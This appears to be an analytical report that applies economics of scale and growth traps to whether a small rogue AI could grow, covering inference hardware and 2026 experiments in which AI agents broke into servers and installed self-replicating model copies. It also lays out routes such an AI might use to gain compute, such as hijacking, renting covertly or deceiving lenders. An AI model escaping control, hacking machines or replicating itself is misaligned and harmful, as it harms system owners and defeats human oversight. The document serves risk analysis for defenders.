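# Minimum efficient scale and indivisible inputs as barriers to the growth of a small rogue AI

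## What a small rogue AI is, and what minimum scale means

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts on its own, outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator. A small rogue AI has little hardware and little money. It might run on a few rented or hijacked servers, while a leading AI company uses many thousands of specialised chips. How much a small rogue AI matters depends heavily on whether it can grow.

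There is a fairly simple argument that a small rogue AI can't grow very far. Some inputs to AI progress come only in large units. Nobody can buy a thousandth of a chip factory and get a thousandth of the chips, and much the same seems to hold for the computer cluster that trains a leading model and for the contract that supplies its power. A company can raise the money for these things all at once, but an illicit actor has to gather it bit by bit and can't buy one until it has the full amount. So it stays below the frontier, which here means the most capable models at a given date and the computing power used to make them.

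If the argument is right, defenders can concentrate on large and fairly visible things such as clusters, substations and factories. If it is wrong, a small rogue AI is an early stage of a large one, and it is easiest to act at the start. The evidence does not immediately settle the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. It also reports that cheap methods of copying a strong model's abilities, and training spread over several sites, have made many AI projects less dependent on big central clusters.

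The definition of "rogue" above is based on control, but other writers define the word by harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could act in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. That definition suits a discussion of the worst outcomes, but using it here would assume an answer to how much a small system can do. A rogue AI in the sense used here may be feeble, and an operator may shut it down within a day. A rogue AI that never comes near the frontier may still do serious damage. The argument about large units concerns whether a small rogue AI can catch up with the frontier, so accepting it does not show that small rogue AIs are safe.

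### Models, chips and the units for counting them

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each node affects the others. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. Inference is running the trained model, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question.

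The weights are a computer file. Whoever has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without further help from the company that made it, and anyone can download the file for an open-weight model. Somebody therefore pays for training once, while inference costs money for as long as the model works.

Analysts measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. They often measure a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 about 3,200 years at top speed. Ten thousand H100s would need about four months, and longer in practice, since real training never reaches a chip's top speed. The operations can be split into portions of any size, so the barrier for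 an actor with one chip is the time the run would take, along with the chip's memory, which is too small for the job.

### Half a bridge

Economists have three terms for the ways in which size can matter, and a bridge illustrates all of them.

An indivisible input is useful only in whole units of some minimum size. A bridge is an example, because half a bridge carries no traffic. A town that has saved half the price cannot build half the bridge and get half the benefit while it saves the rest.

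Nonconvexity is the broader term for any case in which half the inputs give less than half the output. The bridge is an extreme example, since half the inputs give nothing. In milder cases, they give a third or a quarter of the output. In all these cases, growth in small steps can fail because the early steps use their full share of the inputs but produce less than their share of the output.

Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which average cost is at or near its lowest. If only ten cars a day use the finished bridge, each crossing is very expensive. With ten thousand cars a day the cost per crossing is small, and beyond some level of traffic it hardly falls any further. A town with too little traffic pays too much for each crossing but still has a working bridge, which a town with half a bridge does not. People who say that a small rogue AI "lacks scale" may mean either that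 it has a cost disadvantage or that it is missing an indivisible input. The first slows it down, while the second stops it, at least in that line of activity.

The bridge example also shows that an input's size alone doesn't determine whether a small actor can use it. A driver can cross a very large bridge by paying a small toll. Two towns can share the cost of a bridge, an army can seize it, and a ferry can do some of the same work in smaller units. So for each large input to AI, we need to establish both how large it is and how large a piece of it an actor must control to use it. Cloud computing exists largely because those two sizes differ. A finished model, like a bridge, is very expensive to build, but unlike a bridge, it can be copied for almost nothing.

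### Five goals that need different amounts

How much does a rogue AI need? That depends on what for. Five goals are worth keeping apart.

1. Running one copy of a model. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis by a research group that studies trends in AI, gives a few dozen GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI work) as the requirement for one running instance of a frontier model. Smaller models need less.
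2. Running many copies. Once one copy runs, twice the hardware runs twice as many, and the total work done roughly doubles. Beyond the hardware for each additional copy there is no large unit to save up for.
3. Improving the model. This covers further training on a particular skill, and distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned its V3 model in this way for about $10,000, on top of whatever the original training had cost. They add that distillation cannot by itself push past the best existing models, because it needs a stronger teacher to imitate.
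4. Matching the frontier. The first and heaviest stage of training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, again according to Bengio and colleagues. The target also moves, so an actor that reaches last year's frontier has not matched this year's.
5. Making one's own chips. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation, points out that the many essential steps of chip production take place in different countries, and that no single country could do them all alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity.

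Running one copy of the AI takes a few dozen chips, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands, or about a thousand times as many. The further gap between training a frontier model and having a self-sufficient chip industry is hard even to express as a number of chips.

Much of the disagreement about small rogue AIs comes from people arguing about different goals. The claim that a rogue AI needs only a few servers is about running a single copy, while the claim that it needs a data centre and a power station is about training a frontier model, so both can be right. People misapply evidence in the same way. For example, the 2026 experiments on whether models can copy themselves to new machines are relevant to running copies, but they don't show whether a rogue AI could train a better successor.

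The distinction between running more copies of a model and improving it is not perfectly sharp. Leading models now give better answers when they spend more computing power on each question, so an actor that adds chips gets some improvement in quality as well as more copies, without changing the weights. This does little to close the gap with frontier developers, because they can do the same with far more chips.

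### Why the shape of returns matters

Suppose that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) gave an argument for expecting humans to keep at least 99% in the long run. If humans are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems, then each group can "steal" any strategy the AI systems could use to gain influence, meaning it can follow an equivalent one. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI systems do, which leaves the AI systems with 1%.

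The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Taylor considers games in which players divide a fixed total and the rules favour no player over another. Suppose a majority can form 99 blocs of the minority's size, and each bloc draws its moves from the minority's policy. No bloc then expects less than the minority, so the minority can expect at most a hundredth of the total. The majority must know the minority's policy to copy it. Taylor also concedes that, in the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on an actor's situation and what it already has, and that it isn't obvious how to translate one actor's strategy into another's situation.

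Where do returns to scale come in? They decide whether the 99 groups should act separately or together. Under constant returns, where twice the inputs give exactly twice the output, pooling gains them nothing and the shares stay at 99 to 1. If being small were an advantage, the groups could stay apart and each enjoy it. If being large is an advantage, they can pool, and the AI has nobody to pool with. So economies of scale favour the majority further, provided that it can coordinate. (Christiano lists that proviso among eleven ways the assumption might fail: AIs with explicit, easily stated goals might combine more efficiently than people do.)

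Indivisible inputs make this point clearer. Suppose a factory takes 5% of the world's resources to build. Five of the 99 groups can pool their resources to build one. The AI has only 1% and cannot build a fifth of a factory, so it is shut out of that activity unless it can buy or steal the product. Taylor proves an abstract version of this, using a game that rewards only the most popular choice. A majority can privately agree on a random option from a very long list, and outsiders, who have to guess, end up with almost nothing.

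Epoch AI has made a rough estimate of how strong the returns to scale are in AI. It starts from the fact that developers can trade training against inference, because a model with more training needs less computing power to do the same work when it runs. The rate of exchange seems to be about one for one, though Epoch AI stresses the uncertainty. At that rate, an actor that doubles both its training and its inference gets about four times the output, since it runs twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. By the same arithmetic, an actor with a hundredth of the leader's computing power for both purposes would get about a ten-thousandth of the output. The trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude, so this figure only illustrates how steep the penalty for being small might be.

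That penalty applies to an actor that trains its own models. A rogue AI running a copy of the leader's weights benefits from the leader's training without paying for it. With a hundredth of the leader's inference hardware, it gets about a hundredth of the output, which is the constant-returns case again. How much a rogue AI's small scale holds it back therefore depends heavily on how good a ready-made model it can get and how quickly that model goes out of date.

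The same logic applies to growth over time, which Forethought analyzes for countries. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, an economy eight times as large as another stays eight times as large. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the leader pulls away and can end up with nearly everything. Trade works against this by letting countries share in each other's growth. Laggards can also catch up by copying technology that leaders had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. A rogue AI can similarly rent computing power and copy weights, but these options are less dependable for an actor in hiding, because a supplier that finds out who the customer is can cut it off.

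This matters for the strategy-stealing argument too, since in practice the majority can do more than imitate. Christiano notes that it can also stop a minority from doing something harmful. Other considerations favour the minority. A small actor may be able to threaten destruction in a way that the majority has no use for copying. If people cannot build advanced AI that does what they intend, they can't safely copy the strategy of building a smarter AI, and Christiano regards this as the most important way for the argument to fail. An AI that puts all its resources into long-run influence, while humans put in a tenth of theirs, might grow from about 1% of the total to about 10%, which would still leave it far behind the majority. Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a default.

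The argument is about shares of the whole world, but a defender usually has to judge what one system with a certain number of chips can do next. It therefore makes sense to work up from the smallest scale. The first step is a test for telling a true barrier from a cost disadvantage. The analysis can then move from the hardware for a single copy to ways of getting a strong model without training one, then to renting or hijacking more computing power, then to the frontier training run and whether it can be split across scattered machines, and finally to electricity and chip factories. For each of these, an analyst needs to know how big the smallest useful unit is, whether a rogue AI could rent, split, share or take it, and what the AI loses by falling short.

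## How to test whether a minimum size stops growth

Measuring a cost disadvantage takes one line of algebra, but showing that it is a true barrier is harder, because that depends on what else the actor could do and whether it can keep growing while below the minimum size. Economists developed methods for both by studying factories, airlines and farms, and these methods apply fairly well to AI.

### Average cost and the 10% rule

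Take a workshop that pays a fixed cost F every month, however much it makes, plus a further cost c for each unit. Making q units costs F + cq, so the average cost of a unit is

F/q + c

As q grows, the workshop spreads F over more units and the first term, F/q, shrinks. It never reaches zero, so average cost keeps falling toward c without reaching it, and no size is the cheapest. The analyst therefore has to choose a tolerance. If 10% above c is close enough, F/q can be at most c/10, and the minimum efficient scale is q = 10F/c. A tolerance of 5% would double that to 20F/c, so any figure for minimum efficient scale depends partly on the tolerance chosen.

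Suppose F is $1,000 and c is $2. The minimum efficient scale is then 5,000 units a month, at an average cost of $2.20. The average cost rises to $4 at 500 units and $22 at 50. A workshop one hundredth of the efficient size is therefore at a severe disadvantage, paying ten times as much per unit, but it can still make its 50 units a month.

A workshop that sells what it makes can survive only if the price is high enough. Large producers can sell at $2.20, and at that price a workshop making 500 units a month loses $900 a month. The break-even output at a price p is F/(p − c), where F is the monthly fixed cost and c is the cost of each additional unit, so a price of $3 would let a workshop survive at 1,000 units a month. A workshop that makes things for its own use has no market price to match and is limited only by what it can afford. Similarly, a rogue AI that sells its work competes with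 lawful companies that have much lower average costs, while one that uses its computing power for its own purposes just gets less for its money.

The formula also fits a company that trains a model and then runs it, where F is the cost of training and c is the cost of each answer. For an actor that copies the finished weights, F is close to zero, so its minimum efficient scale is too. But it still needs hardware, which doesn't come in arbitrarily small amounts.

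### When capacity comes in blocks

Fixed costs rarely stay fixed as output grows. If the workshop's $1,000 pays for one machine that can make at most 1,000 units a month, making 1,001 units a month takes two machines. More generally, if each block of capacity costs B and handles Q units, the workshop needs n blocks to make q units, where n is q/Q rounded up, and its average cost is nB/q + c. Average cost falls as the workshop uses more of a machine's capacity, then jumps when it has to add another machine.

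| Units a month | Average cost with a single fixed cost of $1,000 | Average cost with a $1,000 machine for every 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 500 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 1,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 1,001 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 2,000 | $2.50 | $3.00 |
| 2,001 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| 10,000 | $2.10 | $3.00 |
| 10,001 | $2.10 | $3.10 |

With blocks, average cost is lowest, at $3, whenever every machine is full. The workshop can reach that minimum with one machine, and further growth never lowers it. Growth does make the jumps in average cost smaller, because the cost of one idle machine matters less to an owner of ten than to an owner of one, so a large actor can mostly ignore the blocks.

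The two cost columns are identical up to 1,000 units, so a very small actor can't tell from its own costs whether it faces one fixed charge or the first of many blocks. Both columns also apply only if the workshop has raised the first $1,000. With $900 it makes nothing, and no cost curve shows this, because a cost curve gives the cost of production for somebody who can pay. Whether a large unit stops a small actor therefore depends on the actor's means as well as on the size of the unit.

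### What counts as a barrier

Economists have long disagreed about when a minimum size stops growth. Bain (1956), in *Barriers to new competition*, counted economies of scale as a barrier if they let established sellers keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. He estimated the share of an industry's capacity that one plant of efficient size would make up. The share was less than about 2.5% in most of the American industries he studied. It was 0.02% to 0.2% for fresh meat packing and 10% to 30% for typewriters.

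Later work suggested that firms need even less scale to be efficient. In a 1990 review summarised in Pollock's *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), Scherer and Ross found that firms of very different sizes in the same industry are often about equally efficient. They also tentatively concluded that American manufacturing was considerably more concentrated than economies of scale required. Small firms may therefore be able to operate even in an industry that large ones dominate.

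Bain's percentages compare a plant's capacity with the size of its market, which matters to a company that can raise the money but worries about flooding the market with its product. A rogue AI has to compare the plant's cost with its own budget, which the percentages don't measure. A meat-packing plant with 0.02% of national capacity is tiny by Bain's measure but still costs far more than somebody with $1,000 can afford.

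In George Stigler's survivor test, which he set out in *The Economies of Scale* (1958), the analyst sorts an industry's firms by size and sees which size classes gain a larger share of output over the years, without estimating costs. The analyst counts classes that gain share as efficient and those that lose it as inefficient. The test is easy to run, and it reflects things that engineers' estimates leave out, such as regulation and the difficulty of managing a big organisation. But as the economic historian Jeremy Atack points out, it only describes which sizes did well, even when its assumptions hold. It is weaker still for rogue AIs, because there is no population of them to sort, and the small AI companies that do survive have bank accounts and enforceable contracts, which a rogue AI may lack.

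Stigler also rejected Bain's idea of a barrier. He defined a barrier as a cost that a newcomer has to bear and established firms do not. The price of a leading training run is therefore not a barrier, since the leaders paid it too. But a rogue AI has to hide, can't sue a supplier that cheats it, and may have to pay a human to sign things. Lawful competitors don't bear the resulting costs, so these costs are barriers by Stigler's definition, even when they are small.

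The third distinction, between fixed and sunk costs, is probably the most useful here. Baumol and Willig (1981), in *Fixed Costs, Sunk Costs, Entry Barriers, and Sustainability of Monopoly*, showed that sunk costs keep newcomers out, but fixed costs alone do not. A fixed cost doesn't vary with output, and a sunk cost is one the owner can't recover by leaving the market. An airline needs a whole plane to open a route, but it can fly the plane elsewhere if the route fails. According to *Economic Foundations*, a Knowledge Problem essay on the theory of natural monopoly that Baumol and Willig developed with John Panzar, the test is whether the owner can repurpose the asset or sell it to another firm.

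A machine that costs $10,000 and resells for $8,000 puts only $2,000 at risk if the owner can sell it. A rogue AI may not be able to, because selling hardware usually involves a delivery address and a traceable payment, and the authorities may seize the machine first. A fixed cost that is mostly recoverable for a company can therefore be sunk for a rogue AI. Money spent on electricity for a failed training run is sunk for everyone.

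### Ways round a large unit

Resale is one of several ways for a small actor to get the use of something large. They all have conditions attached.

Renting divides an input by time. A builder who needs a crane for one day can rent it for that day, but only if an owner is willing to rent it out. Whether an input is indivisible therefore depends on the market as well as on the input itself. The rental market for computing power is large, so for most inputs to AI, the first thing to check is whether they can be rented.

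Under time-sharing, many users run one machine together or in turns. In the workshop example, ten people who each want 100 units a month would pay $12 a unit if each had a machine, but $3 a unit if they shared one. When they share, they have to wait, and the operator can see what each of them is doing.

Several small actors can pool their money to buy the unit together, but they have to find one another, agree on how to divide the proceeds and trust that nobody will steal the machine. For a rogue AI, the obvious partners are copies of itself, which might trust one another more than strangers do. But making a copy doesn't create money, so ten copies have ten times as much to spend as one only if each has acquired its own.

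Borrowing lets an actor buy the whole unit now and repay the loan from what the unit earns. In *Poverty Traps*, a 2026 review of the evidence on poor households, Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues note that a well-functioning credit market would free most people who are held back because they can't afford a large purchase. They add that lenders are reluctant to serve the poorest, who have no collateral. A rogue AI also has no collateral, and it has no legal identity, so it would need a human to borrow for it or a lender it could deceive.

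The last way is to skip the input and buy, steal or copy the finished product, just as almost everyone who wants a car gets one without building a car factory. The size of the factory then doesn't matter, provided that the product is what the actor wanted and the actor doesn't need a newer one every year.

A large unit blocks a small actor only if all of these routes fail. Showing that an input is out of reach therefore means ruling out every route, since one that works is enough. But a route may work only on a small scale. For example, a person can rent one crane without being questioned, but perhaps not fifty. Several routes can also fail together. If suppliers and banks all check who their customers are, an actor with no identity loses renting, borrowing and resale at once, though it can still steal.

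### Growing by small steps

An actor that must buy a large unit can still save up for it. Economic growth ordinarily happens in steps like this, and prices guide each one. A firm keeps buying machines as long as each new one earns more than it costs.

When inputs come in large units, prices may not lead to the best arrangement. In *Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities*, Koopmans and Beckmann (1957) considered indivisible plants that ship goods to one another. They found that no set of prices would sustain the best arrangement, because at any prices someone would gain by moving. Herbert Scarf's *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities* (1994) makes the general point that competitive prices lead to the best result only if production is convex, which it isn't when economies of scale come from significant indivisibilities. An actor that judges each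 small purchase by whether it pays for itself may therefore stop too early, when one large purchase would have been very profitable. An actor that plans ahead can avoid this mistake, but it still needs a way to get from its present size to the larger one.

A simple growth model shows when it can. Let k be the actor's capital, meaning everything it owns that helps it produce. Let f(k) be what it produces each month, s the share of this that it reinvests, and δ the share of its capital that it loses each month to wear, theft or anything else. The monthly change in its capital is

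s·f(k) − δk

An actor with capital k grows if sf(k) − δk is positive and shrinks if it is negative, where f(k) is output, s is the share of output reinvested and δ is the depreciation rate. Suppose f(k) jumps at some threshold because an actor of that size can use a better method of production. For example, let output be 5√k when capital is below 200 and 10√k when it is 200 or more, with s at 0.2 and δ at 0.1.

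With the poor method, reinvestment equals losses when 0.2 × 5√k = 0.1k, which gives a stable size of k = 100. The same calculation for the good method gives k = 400. An actor with 150 reinvests about 12 a month and loses 15, so it shrinks towards 100. An actor with 250 reinvests about 32 and loses 25, so it grows towards 400. The two actors differ only in their starting size. The smaller one is in a growth trap, which means it shrinks or stalls below the threshold although a larger actor would grow.

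Here the jump in output is the dividing line between the two stable sizes. If output instead rises steeply but smoothly, the dividing line is a size between them where reinvestment exactly equals losses. An actor could in theory stay at that size, but the slightest gain would make it grow to the larger stable size, and the slightest loss would make it shrink to the smaller one. Economists call this an unstable steady state.

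A jump in output creates a trap only if the threshold lies above the size the actor can reach with the poor method and below the size the good method can sustain. If the good method were available from a capital of 90, an actor using the poor method would pass that size on its way to 100 and continue to 400. Kraay and McKenzie (2014) make this point in *Do Poverty Traps Exist?* with a similar model, in which lowering the threshold slightly removes the trap.

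Both of those sizes depend on s and δ, and fairly small changes to either can matter more than the threshold itself. If the actor reinvests 40% of its output instead of 20%, the poor method alone would take it to 400, so it passes 200 and the trap disappears. A rogue AI has no household to support, and might well reinvest more than any human business does. If losses double to 20% a month, the stable sizes fall to 25 and 100. The good method can then no longer support the 200 that it requires, and even an actor that starts large shrinks to 25. For a rogue AI, losses include every machine that defenders find and switch off, so defenders can raise δ even if they can't change the size of the unit.

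The model so far holds the reinvestment rate fixed, but a sensible actor would choose it. Skiba (1978), in *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function*, analysed an actor that plans its consumption and investment over an infinite future, where returns increase with size at first and diminish later. Even an actor that plans this far ahead can face a threshold. *Critical Capital Stock in a Continuous-Time Growth Model with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (2015) describes a critical size below which the best plan leads down to the lower steady state and above which it leads up to the higher one. The critical size rises with the discount rate, so an actor that cares less about the future must start larger for growth to be worthwhile. A rogue AI that expects to lose its servers within weeks has reason to discount heavily, so it may have too little to gain from trying to grow.

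Jumps in output are only one possible cause of a trap. *Poverty Traps* (Azariadis and Stachurski, 2005) surveys many others, including market and institutional failures, all of which make it harder to acquire capital, skills or modern technology. A trap can arise, for instance, if s is close to zero for small actors because they spend everything on survival. A rogue AI that has to pay for its servers before it can save anything might be in that position.

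### Do growth traps occur?

The theory is about 70 years old, and the evidence for it is mixed. Most of that evidence concerns poor households, which are very different from rogue AIs but are the small actors economists have studied most closely.

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why do people stay poor?*, make the most detailed case for a trap. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, gave very poor women training and a one-off asset worth about $490, adjusted for local prices. Nearly all of them chose a cow. The researchers randomised which areas got the programme in 2007 and which had to wait, and followed some 6,000 households for up to 11 years. They estimated the threshold at $504 of assets, slightly more than the price of a cow. About a third of the households given an asset were still below it. Over the next four years these households lost 14% of their assets on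 average, while those above the threshold gained 16%. The gap was wider after 11 years.

The households for which a cow was not enough typically fell short by about $16, roughly the price of a cart or a cowshed. A household without a cart can't take milk to a distant market for a better price, so it may not earn enough to keep the cow healthy. Households couldn't rent a cart for one day a week or get a loan to buy one, so the indivisible unit was a cow plus a cart.

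The study's weak point is that the researchers randomised the gift but not the households' prior assets, which determined which of them ended up above the threshold. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) criticise the finding on this and other grounds in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*. They found no persuasive evidence of a threshold in any of seven similar programmes, six of them in other countries, though they acknowledge that their data may have been too limited to detect one. When they reanalysed the original data, the trap appeared to depend on measuring assets on a logarithmic scale, and where a household lived seemed to explain its growth better than what it had owned.

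Balboni and colleagues replied in May 2026. They accept that on an ordinary scale the estimated curve shows growth at every starting size. But they argue that households differ, so a curve that averages over them can hide a real trap or suggest a false one. They think the lasting divergence between households in areas with the programme and those in areas without it is better evidence. They also accept that they can't identify which households were trapped. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since Karlan and colleagues have little doubt that thresholds exist for some households, but doubt that anyone can demonstrate one for a broad population.

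Kraay and McKenzie had raised a more basic objection in their 2014 review. A trap of this kind requires a wide gap between small and large ways of making a living, and they found no such gap in most places. In a survey of about 2,200 small businesses in Sri Lankan cities, 10% of the owners had started with $100 or less and 23% with $500 or less, and the rest were spread over a wide range above that. If there are ten ways to make a living instead of two, each needing a bit more capital than the one before, an owner can grow mostly in small steps instead of one large jump. Tiny businesses can also be very profitable for their size. In one set of experiments, small grants to Sri Lankan owners earned about 5% a month on average, although the return for women was close to zero.

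The exceptions that Kraay and McKenzie accept are mostly remote places with one way to earn a living. The best example is cattle herding in Ethiopia. In a study of 55 households over 17 years, which Bandiera and colleagues summarise, the estimated threshold was 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd with which a family can migrate to better pasture in the dry months. Families with fewer animals have to stay near home, where the land can't support a larger herd.

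Even where a threshold exists, households below it aren't always trapped. Edward Jee pooled 27 experiments on cash and asset transfers, covering nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries, and in 2025 reported signs of traps in roughly half of them. According to Bandiera and colleagues, Jee found 59% of households below their local threshold but only 25% in a trap. The other households below the threshold either could cross it without help or would have ended up at the same low level wherever they had started.

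Traps seem to occur when there is no intermediate step between a small activity and a large one, and to be rare when there are many. So the size of a frontier training run matters less than whether a rogue AI can profitably use ten chips, then a hundred, then a thousand. If it can, it can keep growing as long as it doesn't lose machines faster than it adds them. This evidence doesn't give a probability that a rogue AI would get stuck, and it would be a mistake to infer one from it.

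### Four questions for every input

The most common error is to mistake a high price for an indivisibility. A kilogram of gold is expensive, but a thousandth of the money buys a thousandth of the gold. The cart in Bangladesh cost only about $16, yet half a cart was useless. The cost of developing a leading AI system therefore doesn't show, by itself, that an indivisibility exists. To find out, an analyst has to ask what a tenth of the money would buy. If it would buy a tenth of the benefit, the small actor is just poor. For many AI inputs, it would probably buy less than a tenth of the benefit but more than nothing.

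An analyst may also make the opposite error and assume that a small actor can get a part because it is cheap, even though nobody will sell it to that actor.

Four questions cover most of what an analyst needs to know about an input.

1. How big is the smallest useful unit? This should include whatever the unit needs in order to work. In the Bangladeshi villages the answer was a cow and a cart, and an analyst who priced only the cow would have set the threshold too low.
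2. Does the actor have to hold all of it at once? Somebody can read a long book one borrowed volume at a time, but a bridge has to be complete before the first car crosses. If the actor can use the input in stages, a large total may only mean a long wait.
3. Which substitutes exist, and how much can each supply? The candidates are renting, sharing, pooling, resale, borrowing, taking the finished product and using a different method that works at a smaller size. An actor in hiding may be able to use some of these only in small amounts, or only until somebody notices.
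4. What does the actor lose by being smaller? The loss might be a 10% higher cost, a tenfold higher cost or the whole activity. An actor with higher costs can still grow if it reinvests more than it loses, so the analyst should work out s·f(k) − δk at the actor's present size, and again at each larger size up to the one that worries the defender.

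## The smallest hardware that can run one copy

A machine that runs a model has to hold the model's weights in memory, so memory sets the smallest useful unit for inference. The size of that unit is easy to calculate. The individual numbers in the weights are called parameters, and

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

At 16 bits, a common precision for newly trained models, each parameter takes two bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 GB to hold its parameters.

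A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each one. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB a second from its own memory, while a good solid-state drive in a home computer supplies perhaps 5 GB a second. A chip with half the arithmetic power takes only about twice as long, but one with half the memory has to keep fetching weights from the drive and may run hundreds of times more slowly.

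Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion at a time, as its name indicates. That makes it faster, but all 26 billion still have to be in memory, because the next token may need a different 4 billion.

The machine also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token so far, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, this takes about 131 kilobytes per token. A task with 100,000 tokens of instructions, notes and results needs 13 GB, nearly as much as the 16 GB of weights. Two tasks running at once can share the weights, but each needs its own working memory.

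### Fitting GLM-5.2 into a server

GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it ranked second on a leaderboard for building websites, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It has 744 billion parameters according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, or 753 billion according to Kaitchup's *This Week in Open Models*.

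A standard server holds eight H100s with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all. The table uses the lower parameter count and leaves out working memory.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | H100s needed | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 19 | 3 |
| 8 | 744 GB | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 372 GB | 5 | 1 |

At 8 bits, the model is 104 GB too large for one server, so its operator needs a second server and leaves much of it idle. At 4 bits, the model fits on one server and leaves 268 GB for working memory. These numbers are roughly in line with Epoch AI's figure of a few dozen GPUs for one instance of a frontier model.

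A model can run on less than 372 GB of fast memory, but slowly. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, describes software that keeps a model of about this size on a drive, as a 370 GB file, and reads the parts it needs for each token. From a cold start, it reads about 11 GB per token, and under the best conditions the model writes about one token a second. At that speed, 100,000 tokens take 28 hours. A patient owner can therefore run a very strong model on a home computer. The memory floor is the minimum for running a model at a useful speed, and a machine below it can still run the model but produces much less output.

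### What compression and splitting cost

Storing a parameter in fewer bits means rounding it. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, but four bits only 16. Software limits the rounding error by giving each small group of parameters its own scale. Compression to 8 bits usually reduces quality very little, and compression to 4 bits somewhat more. Below 4 bits, quality tends to fall quickly.

A small loss of accuracy can matter a lot in a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If compression lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, it finishes only 13% of the time. Developers can also remove some of a model's parameters, and Kaitchup mentions a version of GLM-5.2 cut down this way. This carries a similar risk of losing abilities that short tests don't measure.

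The alternative is to split the model across several machines. Each machine can hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. The model can't start on a new token until the last one has been through every machine, so the delays on the links add up. With 15 machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds per link, each token takes an extra 0.75 seconds. If every machine instead handles part of every layer, the machines must exchange results many times per token. Sixty exchanges at 50 milliseconds would add three seconds. Inside a server, the links are so fast that these delays hardly matter. (Training over slow links is a separate problem, because it has to move far more data.)

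A small actor can therefore get below the memory floor by giving up quality, speed or both. Two experiments in 2026 tested how small a model can be and still set up another copy.

### Copying onto machines with data-centre chips

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the first of these experiments. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents (models that can run commands on a computer) to break into a named server and install a complete working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

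Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 119 GB of weights, so it needs two H100 GPUs, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

In the best-known result, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 6% to 81% across three generations in less than a year. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

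| Model | Released | Runs | Took full control of the server | Installed a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. The samples are small, but chance doesn't explain a rise this large. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

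Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves. The Qwen models copied themselves, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. Air and colleagues also tested two models with 35 billion parameters, one a generation newer than the other, on the same type of chip. The older model succeeded in none of its 25 runs and the newer one in 4 of 31. With so few runs, the difference could be luck, but it is what one would expect if the hardware needed for replication is shrinking as small models improve.

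The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention after the first instruction. In the controlled version of the test, however, the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a chain with one attempt at each step would complete all three about one time in a thousand. A real system could try more than once. In an experiment that Clark summarises in a newsletter on AI research, other copies retried the machines that had resisted the first attempt.

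### How much the weak targets matter

Critics objected that the servers were far too easy to break into. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to soft jelly.

Air and colleagues concede most of this. They built the servers themselves, gave each one a single simple weakness, and left out the monitoring and other defences that a real company would have. They also told the agent which server to attack, and every server had suitable chips. They reply that the new result concerns what happens after a break-in, and that hacking skill is improving separately.

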